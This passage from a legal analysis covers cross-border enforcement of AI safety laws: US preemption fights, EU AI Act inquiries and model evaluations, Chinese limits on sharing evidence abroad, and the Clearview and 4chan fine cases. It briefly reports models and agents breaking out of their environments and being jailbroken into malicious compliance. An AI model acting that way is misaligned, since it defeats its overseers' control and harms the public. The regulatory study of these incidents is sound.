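States also face a constitutional limit that clearer drafting cannot remove. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce, and courts infer that states may not interfere with such commerce too much, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California ban on selling meat from pigs kept in very small pens. They argued that California was really regulating farms in other states, where nearly all the pigs were kept. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge. A state may set conditions for goods sold within it, even if producers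 elsewhere have to change their methods. The Court distinguished the ban from laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state.

On this reasoning, New York can probably impose safety duties on a Chinese developer whose model New Yorkers use. Its case would be much weaker against a developer that never offered the model there. MultiState thinks the territorial clause could help New York's law survive such a challenge.

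A foreign developer, unlike one in Texas, could argue that a state AI law interferes with US foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, because the law interfered with the president's diplomacy over compensation. If the US and China agreed on how to exchange safety information about AI models, a Chinese developer could object to the disclosure rules in California's SB 53 on the same ground. Without such an agreement, the argument is weak because SB 53 treats American and foreign developers alike.

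### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a single statute. Two proposals to override most state AI laws failed in 2025. Senators voted 99–1 to remove one from the budget bill, and Republican leaders left the other out of the annual defence bill, as Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported.

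President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Butler is right about the order itself, which instructs federal officials and does not repeal any state law. The administration still needs a court to find a state law unconstitutional or in conflict with a valid federal law. xAI and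 the Justice Department had sued over Colorado's Act, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder one before any court ruled.

Proposals in Congress have become more favorable to state laws. A House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which make up nearly all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But Trahan's revision of 19 November would set only a minimum and leave more protective state laws in place.

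*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills as of 4 December and found that none would override stronger state laws. Under a federal minimum, it could still be unclear which law is more protective, for example if a state requires faster incident reports and the federal law requires better audits. None of the bills has passed, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

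### Laws that differ and laws that contradict each other

Companies often complain that laws conflict when they only differ. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened. A developer that reports to both states by New York's deadline complies with both laws.

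In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that US antitrust law should not apply to conduct that British law permitted. The US Supreme Court found no conflict, because British law did not require the conduct and the reinsurers could have complied with both laws.

No law is strictest on every duty, so a company that wants to follow the strictest rules has to identify them duty by duty. The EU has the lowest computing threshold, New York has a shorter deadline than California, and South Korea requires even some companies with no frontier model to appoint a representative. One failure can break several laws, and Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) warn in *Global AI Governance Overview* that the penalties can accumulate.

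Outright contradictions between EU, American and Chinese AI rules are rarer than Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest when they call the three approaches "fundamentally incompatible". One possible conflict is over politically sensitive answers. China's Interim Measures require a service to uphold core socialist values and avoid content that undermines state power or national unity. In July 2025, an executive order required US agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. If someone asks a model what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, no single answer is likely to satisfy both governments. But the Chinese duty covers services to the public in China and the American one covers federal purchases, so a company can obey both by giving different answers in different places.

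It has no such option if two governments make opposite demands about the same act. Chinese makers of vitamin C were in this position after they agreed on export prices and quantities. American buyers sued them for price-fixing, and the companies, supported by China's commerce ministry, replied that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. AI companies are most likely to face such a conflict because of laws that forbid giving evidence to foreign authorities.

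### Separate versions and blocked countries

The operator of a hosted service can change the filters, the instructions or even the model itself for users in different countries. It can also block a country altogether, as some American forums did with British visitors because of the UK's Online Safety Act. Some users will disguise their location, but a company that makes a serious effort to keep them out has a good argument that it does not serve that country.

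Neither method works well for published weights. The developer can release a version for each country, but anyone can download any of them and change it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Someone could just as easily remove a safeguard that the EU required. Blocking downloads from Germany stops only people who use the blocked page, since a user in another country can copy the files to a different site. The block helps the developer more than it protects people in Germany, because it also strengthens the developer's claim to be outside EU law.

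When countries' laws differ but don't conflict, an open-weight developer can comply by meeting the strictest testing and documentation requirements before release, since one thorough set of tests can satisfy many regulators. If countries require opposite behaviour from the model, the developer can't satisfy them all with one set of weights. It has to leave the firms that run the model in each country to add their own filters.

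### Comity and orders from a foreign government

When two countries' laws both apply, one country may refrain from applying its own out of respect for the other, a practice called comity. A legislature can also write similar restraint into a law in advance. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own, and New York's law does the same. Neither law extends this to foreign rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office does not satisfy the duty to report in California.

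Courts can also show restraint in individual cases, but a company cannot count on it. Buyers sued the vitamin C makers in 2005 and won a judgment of about $147 million at trial. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that American judges should give respectful consideration to a foreign government's account of its own law but need not accept it. The appeals court then examined Chinese law for itself, concluded in 2021 that the law had required the price-fixing, and dismissed the case on grounds of comity.

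The companies had also relied on a related defence, foreign sovereign compulsion, under which a court does not punish a company for something a foreign government forced it to do. American courts accept this defence only if the government ordered the conduct, generally on its own territory, and backed the order with a real threat of punishment. Permission or encouragement is not enough. The EU AI Act contains no such defence.

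AI developers will rarely be able to show that one country's law compelled them to break another's. Chinese law does not order companies to publish their weights or forbid them to test for dangerous capabilities, so a Chinese developer that skipped the EU's required evaluations would have done so by choice. Completing China's algorithm filing would show only that it was allowed to serve the Chinese public. The developer would have a better argument if the European Commission demanded a corrected model and China's export rules stopped it from sending one abroad. Even then, the Commission could reply that the developer was free to remove the old version from the repository.

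## Getting documents and model access from a company abroad

A regulator that has shown its law applies to a foreign company still has to find out what the company did. The company holds most of the evidence, such as training records, safety test results and logs of how people used the model. The regulator therefore depends on the company's answers unless it can test the model itself or another government helps.

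### The steps of an EU inquiry

A foreign developer's authorised representative in the EU must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and give it to the AI Office on request. Some of the evidence should therefore already be in Europe when an inquiry starts.

The next step is a request for information, which may follow a "structured dialogue" between the AI Office and the company. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask for the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Only the model's provider or its representative has to answer. Article 91 does not let the Commission question the repository that hosts the weights or a firm that built a product on them. It also gives the Commission no power to search premises,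 which it has in competition cases.

Under Article 92, as published on ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit. It may do so if the information it has gathered from the company is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 outside experts. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, while a third of its members can authorise a request for information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

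The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets the practical rules. The Commission can demand access to a model through an API, and to its source code, its weights and the computers that host it. It can ask for at least as much access as the company's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds, so the company cannot hinder the tests with a slow connection. It can also make the company switch off logging of the tests, so the developer cannot learn the questions and train the model to answer them.

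The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, including members of the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, or had a contract with one in the previous 12 months. The company may object to an expert but has no veto.

The Commission must send a company preliminary findings before it can fine the company. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The 21-day minimum applies only to this reply. For information requests, the Commission sets the deadline case by case and can extend it if the company gives good reasons.

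The company can see the evidence against it only at this stage. It receives every document cited in the findings, with other firms' secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and experts can generally read the whole file, but they may not show it to the company. A customer of the developer could therefore give its own test results to the AI Office without revealing its trade secrets to the developer's staff.

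If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, without waiting for any of this. It must first make a prima facie finding that a provider has broken the Act.

### When nobody answers

If a developer has not appointed a representative, the AI Office can still write to its headquarters. In *Continental Can* (1973), the EU's Court of Justice held that a Commission decision took effect once it reached an American company, and that the company could not change this by refusing to take notice of the decision. Proving that a letter reached the developer is harder if the developer is a loose group of programmers with no office.

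Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office titled these requests "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it answers falsely. A formal decision can then require it to answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence for AI, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company does not reply and can fine the company if that also fails. However, the AI Act does not distinguish between two kinds of request and allows fines for failing to comply with a request, so a company that ignores the first one risks a fine.

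A company is also unlikely to avoid a fine by waiting. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose one, or five years from the end of the breach if it is continuing. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time spent in court.

Meanwhile, the AI Office can seek evidence through the channels it has opened for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. These channels can provide evidence that the Office cannot compel under Article 91, but they depend on somebody choosing to come forward.

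A company abroad can contest an inquiry at the outset, as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, did in Italy. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the reply completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which investigated how it warned users about false answers. The company offered changes, and the authority made them binding and closed the case in January 2026.

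### The first requests of August 2026

Press reports differ on the date and number of the first requests, mainly because they describe different stages and two separate sets of questions. Mätzler, whose firm acts as EU representative for model providers, dates the requests to 24 August. On 26 August, Euractiv published an interview about them with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The Commission confirmed them at its press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

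Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* gives a combined total of more than 30 recipients for the security and copyright questions. Virkkunen's more precise account to Euractiv ties that number to copyright alone. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries.

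The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not give their number, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. It asked three main things:

- how companies protect their models against theft, by people or by an AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
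- how they monitor a model's use after release.

On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Virkkunen told the panel that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests after their models' break-ins. According to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the Commission's questions to the two companies among the main news.

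It is not public whether any Chinese open-weight developer received or answered a request. Virkkunen has said only that the safety requests went to providers around the world. A Chinese developer that had published no summary of its training data would have met the criterion for receiving the copyright questions, but the Commission may not have written to it.

### How many inquiries the AI Office can run

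The AI Office has about 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Both figures can be right if a few of the safety staff work in other units.

The AI Office has more than 30 companies to question and roughly one safety specialist for each. That is enough staff to read the companies' answers, but a thorough evaluation takes much more work, because a team has to set up the model, design tests and defend the results against the company's lawyers. Even with outside experts, the Office can probably conduct only a few evaluations at once, so it will have to choose which companies to evaluate. An uncooperative company with few European users may not be a high priority.

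National authorities are unlikely to make up the difference soon. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a national authority that needs information about a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office to request it. A German regulator therefore doesn't have to pursue a Chinese developer by itself, but these requests add to the work of the same 40 people.

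### Help from foreign regulators and prosecutors

The AI Office can ask a regulator in another country for help, but without an agreement the other regulator has no duty to respond. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only if they have an arrangement that adequately protects confidentiality. Governments' AI safety institutes can compare testing methods without such an arrangement, but they need one to share a company's internal records.

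Getting such help from China can take economic pressure, as the US experience with audit inspections shows. For years Chinese authorities kept American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law under which those companies could be removed from American exchanges if inspections remained blocked. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and by December the US audit regulator reported that it had complete access. The EU could apply similar pressure to a Chinese developer that earns money in Europe, but it would have much less leverage over one that only gives away model weights.

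Criminal cases have a more formal route, mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to collect evidence, usually under a treaty. The requested state often requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and it can refuse on grounds such as national security. Requests commonly take months. A German prosecutor investigating an injury caused by negligence could use this route, but the Commission cannot use it to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, because breaching them is not a crime.

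Prosecutors in the EU now have a quicker way to get data. Since 18 August 2026, a regulation on electronic evidence has let judicial authorities order data directly from a provider that offers certain services in the EU, wherever it stores the data. The provider normally has ten days to comply. To order the contents of messages, authorities must generally be investigating a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. Negligent injury in Germany just meets this threshold, with a maximum of three years. The regulation covers services that store data for their users, so it probably covers a model repository and may cover a chatbot that keeps users' conversations. A provider can object that obeying would break another country's law, and a court then reviews the order.

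Authorities can more easily pressure a company that has local premises. In July 2025 the social network X refused to give French prosecutors its recommendation algorithm and data about posts, and called their criminal investigation politically motivated. In February 2026 investigators searched X's office in Paris. They could not have done this to a developer whose only connection with France was that people there could download its model.

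### Documents for a civil lawsuit

An injured person who sues a foreign company must first notify it of the claim. Germany, China, Singapore and the United States all belong to the Hague Service Convention of 1965, under which each country has a central authority that delivers court documents from abroad. China does not accept service by post, so papers for a Chinese developer have to go through China's Ministry of Justice, which can take many months. If no proof of delivery arrives within six months, the convention lets courts in some countries proceed if they have made every reasonable effort to get it.

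The Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 lets a court in one country ask a court in another to question a witness or obtain documents. Many countries restrict its use for the broad searches common in American litigation. China hands over only documents that the request clearly lists and that are directly and closely connected to the dispute. A claimant who does not know what the developer's test reports are called, or whether they exist, will find it difficult to make such a request. The convention covers only civil and commercial matters, so the EU's AI Office cannot use it for its own inquiries.

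Evidence in the United States is often easier to get. A federal statute, section 1782 of title 28, lets a participant in a foreign case ask an American court to order a person or company in its district to produce documents. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the statute could even apply to a competition complaint before the European Commission. Judges remain free to refuse, however, and the lower court later denied the request, which the Commission had opposed. A claimant in a German court could use the statute to seek the repository's records of when the developer uploaded a model, which versions it offered and what warnings it displayed.

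The claimant may not need a court at first to get evidence about the conversation itself. EU data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, and it applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A chatbot company that kept the conversation would usually have to provide it.

### Chinese restrictions on giving evidence abroad

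Even a Chinese developer that wants to cooperate may need its government's permission. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law (2021) bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. In serious cases the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the company can lose its business licence. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal data. Other Chinese laws require approval before anyone in China helps with a foreign criminal case, and bar foreigners from collecting evidence in China without permission.

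The Data Security Law does not define "foreign law enforcement body". In Chinese usage the term commonly includes administrative regulators as well as the police, so a cautious company would treat the AI Office as such a body and ask the Chinese government for approval before answering an Article 91 request. The government could then delay the answer, remove parts of it or forbid it.

The restriction covers only data stored in China, so it does not apply to copies held elsewhere, such as published weights or the technical documentation that a developer's representative keeps in the EU. A developer could limit what the representative holds by sending as little as possible, but incomplete documentation would itself breach the AI Act.

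Foreign courts do not always accept such restrictions as an excuse. In 2019 a US appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day on Chinese banks that refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks argued that Chinese law required US investigators to request the records through the mutual assistance treaty. The court rejected this argument, partly because China had a poor record of answering such requests. The decision put pressure on the banks because they had business in the United States. A Chinese developer with no business or assets abroad would have more to fear from the Chinese government than from EU regulators.

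### Testing a model without the developer's help

Without the developer's help, an authority can learn far more about an open-weight model than about a hosted one. Article 92 lets the AI Office request access but does not require it to, so the Office can evaluate a copy it downloaded itself.

| What the authority wants to know | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| How the model responds to dangerous requests | It can test the service as a customer, but the company may recognise the account, block it or change the model | It can repeat tests on an unchanging copy without the developer knowing |
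| How easily someone can remove the safeguards | It can try to get around them with cleverly worded prompts, and sometimes through a fine-tuning service | It can also retrain a copy and measure how much work removal takes |
| How much computation went into training | It has to rely on outside estimates | It can count the model's parameters, but needs to know how much data the developer used |
| What the developer's own safety tests found | It needs the developer, unless the results are public | It needs the developer, unless the results are public |
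| What the model told a particular user | The company or the user may have a record | The firm that ran the copy may have a record, or the user may |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. It didn't need consent from DeepSeek or China because it ran the company's published weights on its own servers. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

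Weights also help an authority check whether a model exceeds the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. A common approximation for the number of training operations is

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's individual weights and tokens are the fragments of text used in training. If a model has 400 billion parameters, 10^25 operations correspond to about 4.2 trillion tokens. A developer that advertises training on 15 trillion tokens would then be far above the threshold, at about 3.6×10^25. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation counts only those. It also misses some of the computation, such as the generation of artificial training data, so it works better as a reason to ask questions than as final proof.

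Only a developer's records or employees can show what it knew before release, whether it tested for a particular danger and how it responded to earlier incidents. Whether it broke its duties may depend on these facts, which the model's weights do not show. Tests of the original weights may also give wrong results for a service that runs a modified copy with extra filters.

In the running case, the AI Office can download the Chinese developer's weights from the US repository and test them while it waits for an answer to its Article 91 request. The Office cannot send such a request to the Singapore company, which is not the model's provider, so a German authority would have to question that company about its service. The injured user should first ask the Singapore company for the conversation, since it is the evidence closest to the injury and the user can get it without help from anyone in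 China.

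## Making a fine or a regulator's order effective abroad

If the European Commission finds that a developer has broken the AI Act, it can fine the developer or order it to change or withdraw the model. Under the EU's founding treaties, a Commission fine can be enforced like a court judgment in every member state, so bailiffs can seize whatever the developer owns there. If the developer's property is outside the EU, the Commission needs help from a foreign court and will probably not get it.

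### Why courts refuse to collect another state's fines

US Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825, in a case about a captured slave ship, that "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." English judges had been refusing to apply foreign tax laws since the 18th century. The usual justification is that a fine is an exercise of state power, which ends at the border, so a court that collected a foreign fine would be using its own power for another government. Judges also prefer not to decide which governments' penalties deserve enforcement, because a refusal could cause a diplomatic dispute.

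In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a creditor tried to collect a New York judgment in Maryland. The judgment was based on a New York law that made company directors personally liable for the company's debts if they signed a false statement about its capital. Maryland's courts refused to enforce the judgment because they considered the law penal. The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes an offence against the public, but not if it compensates a private person for an injury, whatever the law calls the payment.

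An AI Act fine is a penalty on this test, since it punishes a breach of public law and none of it goes to an injured person. A foreign court is more likely to help a regulator that is recovering money for victims. In 2009 the English Court of Appeal let the US Securities and Exchange Commission freeze a man's assets in England because the agency intended to return the money to investors he had allegedly defrauded.

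Most US states have written the rule into statute by adopting one of two model laws, from 1962 and 2005, on foreign money judgments. Both require courts to recognise foreign judgments for a sum of money that meet certain conditions, and both exclude taxes and any "fine or other penalty". The 2005 version excludes a judgment only "to the extent" that it is a penalty, so a court can still enforce the part that compensates someone. A regulator could not avoid the exclusion by first having a court in its own country turn the fine into a judgment, because the payment would still be a penalty. Neither law covers an order to do something, such as withdraw an AI model.

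The 2005 law leaves judges free to recognise an excluded judgment out of comity, but Marshall's older rule would still be an obstacle. Civil judgments for damages have their own rules.

Governments can agree to set the rule aside. EU countries collect many of each other's fines under a 2005 decision, and many states help each other collect taxes. The EU has no such agreement on AI fines with the United States or China.

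### Fines and orders under the AI Act

Article 101 of the AI Act limits a fine on the provider of a general-purpose model to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider broke its obligations intentionally or negligently. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists ignored information requests, misleading answers and refusal of access to the model as grounds for a fine.

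In the running case, the Chinese developer has a turnover of €300 million. Three percent of that is €9 million, less than €15 million, so the ceiling is €15 million, or 5% of turnover. If its turnover were €2 billion, the ceiling would be €60 million.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies, and it can exceed a small developer's entire income. The fixed sum also helps the Commission when a private company hides its accounts, because it sets a ceiling that does not depend on knowing the turnover. The fine may be far below the limit, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. The company can appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

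Orders come under Article 93. The Commission can require a provider to:

- meet duties it has neglected, such as writing documentation or appointing a representative;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern;
- restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission usually talks to the company first. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make those promises binding and close the matter. On 11 September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen regards the public mention of recalls in connection with specific incidents as new. It is a separate problem how far a recall could affect copies already downloaded.

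A company that ignores an Article 93 order under the AI Act can be fined again under Article 101, up to the same ceiling. Unlike the EU's rules for online platforms, Article 101 has no daily penalty that grows until the company obeys. A company that can safely ignore the first fine can therefore usually ignore the order too, unless the Commission can persuade a third party, such as a website that hosts the model's weights, to carry it out.

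### Collecting from a company with no assets in the EU

A company without a European office may still have assets in Europe. The Commission can look for bank accounts, money owed by European customers, shares in a subsidiary, patents and trademarks. It cannot collect the fine from the company's authorised representative, because Article 101 provides for fines only on the provider.

This puts AI developers in very different positions. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Dublin and many paying customers in Europe. Alibaba, the Chinese maker of the Qwen models, has a cloud business with data centres in Frankfurt, so a Chinese headquarters does not always put a company's money out of reach. A smaller developer that publishes weights on an American website and earns its income in China may own nothing in the EU, in which case the Commission can collect nothing. The Commission could not collect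 from an American bank account either, because US state laws on enforcing foreign judgments exclude fines. No treaty lets a Chinese court collect for the Commission.

The debt remains, and could cause the company problems years later if it wanted to open a European office, sign a large European customer or sell itself to a firm with European assets. A developer with such plans therefore has a reason to settle, unlike one that only wants people to use its model.

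### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a company in New York, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet. A police officer can upload a picture of a suspect and get matching photographs with links to where they appeared. European data protection authorities decided that Clearview had no right to collect photographs of Europeans without their knowledge, ordered it to stop, and fined it.

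| Authority | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the earlier order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more if it did not stop |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | About £7.5 million |

Clearview's EU fines total nearly €96 million, not counting the extra Dutch penalty. There is no public sign that it has paid any of this. The company said it had no place of business or customers in the EU, and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. It did not object to that decision by the deadline, so it lost the right to appeal. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

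Clearview did fight in Britain, where the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had issued a fine and an order to delete British residents' data. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled both. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal thought Clearview's activities were connected closely enough to Britain for British law to apply in principle, but fell outside the law's subject matter. Clearview's customers were foreign police forces and security agencies, and the tribunal thought the law did not cover work done for them.

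The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal accepted three of its four grounds. A private company is not exempt from British data protection law just because its customers are foreign governments, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The law can also apply to a company that does not monitor anyone itself, if its work is related to monitoring by somebody else, according to the tribunal's own summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). A firm that supplies a tool can therefore come under British law because of what its customers do with it.

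The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which still has to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine is right. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* reports that Clearview has permission to appeal against the ruling on reach. British law bars the ICO from collecting the fine until the appeals end. More than four years after imposing it, the ICO has won on jurisdiction, at least for now, but has collected nothing. If it wins the rest of the case, it will have the same difficulty collecting the fine as the Dutch and French regulators.

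### Ofcom and 4chan

The dispute between Ofcom and 4chan began with a request for a document. In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of how likely users were to meet illegal content on the site, and got no reply. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records the penalties that followed:

- In October 2025, £20,000 for ignoring two information requests, and £100 a day for up to 60 days.
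- In March 2026, £450,000 for having no effective age checks to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal content and £20,000 for missing terms of service. If 4chan did not correct these failures by 2 April, it would owe a further £800 a day until 1 June at the latest.

The first daily penalty reached its maximum of £6,000. The second could have added £48,000, bringing the total to £594,000. These fines were small compared with the maximum Ofcom can impose, which is £18 million or 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. One of the requests that 4chan ignored was for its revenue figures.

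Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) shows that the equivalent of only one to three full-time employees worked on the case each month. Ofcom had taken legal advice on whether it could enforce penalties against companies with no presence in Britain, but would not release the advice. It held no strategy papers or risk assessments about collecting penalties from such companies. It also said that the law prevented it from revealing whether 4chan had paid the first fine.

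4chan and the company behind another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated their free speech and other constitutional rights. They also said the demands had no legal effect in the United States because Ofcom had sent them by email instead of using the US-UK treaty on legal assistance, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*.

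Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026. American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits, except over commercial activity. The forums relied on that exception, but the judge held that Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses do not do. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, quotes him as saying that the companies wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

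Ofcom won the case, but the ruling brought it no closer to collecting its fines. The judge did not decide whether Ofcom's demands were constitutional or whether an American court would enforce its fines, but he suggested that 4chan would have two good defences if Ofcom tried to collect. First, American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. In 1995, one refused on free-speech grounds to enforce a British libel judgment. Second, even if the fines were constitutional, American courts "are not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments", according to the ruling as quoted by Byrne. The second defence matters more for AI safety because it does not depend on whether the case concerns speech.

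Scottish Legal News reports that Ofcom has since renewed its demand for the £520,000 and that 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster. The site is still operating.

Ofcom has struggled to collect fines from other companies besides 4chan. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, reproduces a report of testimony by Ofcom's chief executive that companies had paid only two of the 11 fines issued under the Online Safety Act since March 2025. Four of the fined sites had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. But this record understates the law's effect, because Ofcom mostly fines companies that have already refused to cooperate. By Byrne's own count, Ofcom had sent demands to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients. The others may not have complied fully, but they did not think it safe to refuse outright.

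### Shield laws and retaliation against regulators

American companies already have a defence if a foreign regulator tries to collect a fine in the United States. Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act, which has versions in both houses, and the House's HOMEFRONT Act, would also let them take legal action before a regulator tries to collect. Byrne, who campaigns for the GRANITE Act, says both bills would remove immunity from foreign authorities that censor Americans and let the people and companies targeted sue them in federal court. 4chan lost its case because of this immunity. In 2010 Congress passed a narrower protection, the SPEECH Act, which stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American protections for free speech.

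The Trump administration has also acted against regulators and the companies that obey them:

- In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission warned American technology companies that it might act against them for complying with EU and British rules on online content, as The Record reports.
- In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the EU's law on online platforms. The others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.
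- In July 2025 the administration imposed sanctions on a Brazilian Supreme Court judge who had given orders to American social media companies, which it lifted in December. It also put an extra 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because of such orders. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency law behind that tariff does not authorise tariffs at all.

Supporters of such measures argue that a company which obeys the law at home should not have to follow the rules of every country where its website is available. Even a fine that nobody can collect can do harm, because it frightens small companies into obeying, makes banks and investors nervous, and may put managers at risk when they travel. The current law is also lopsided, because a foreign agency can send threatening demands to an American company, but the company can't get an American court to rule on them until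 the agency tries to collect.

Europe has shield laws, which limit the effect of foreign judgments and sanctions. A British law of 1980 stops British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiple damages, which are common in American antitrust cases, and lets some companies that have paid such damages recover part of the money. An EU law of 1996 forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. China adopted rules in 2021 that let its commerce ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict Chinese companies' dealings with other countries.

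Defenders of the regulators reply that a country may set conditions for services its residents use. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) notes that the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see, so an American company can limit its controls to British visitors. Judge Contreras noted that the forums could also challenge Ofcom in the British courts. If Congress strips foreign regulators of immunity, other countries may let their own companies sue American regulators, which regularly enforce American law against foreigners.

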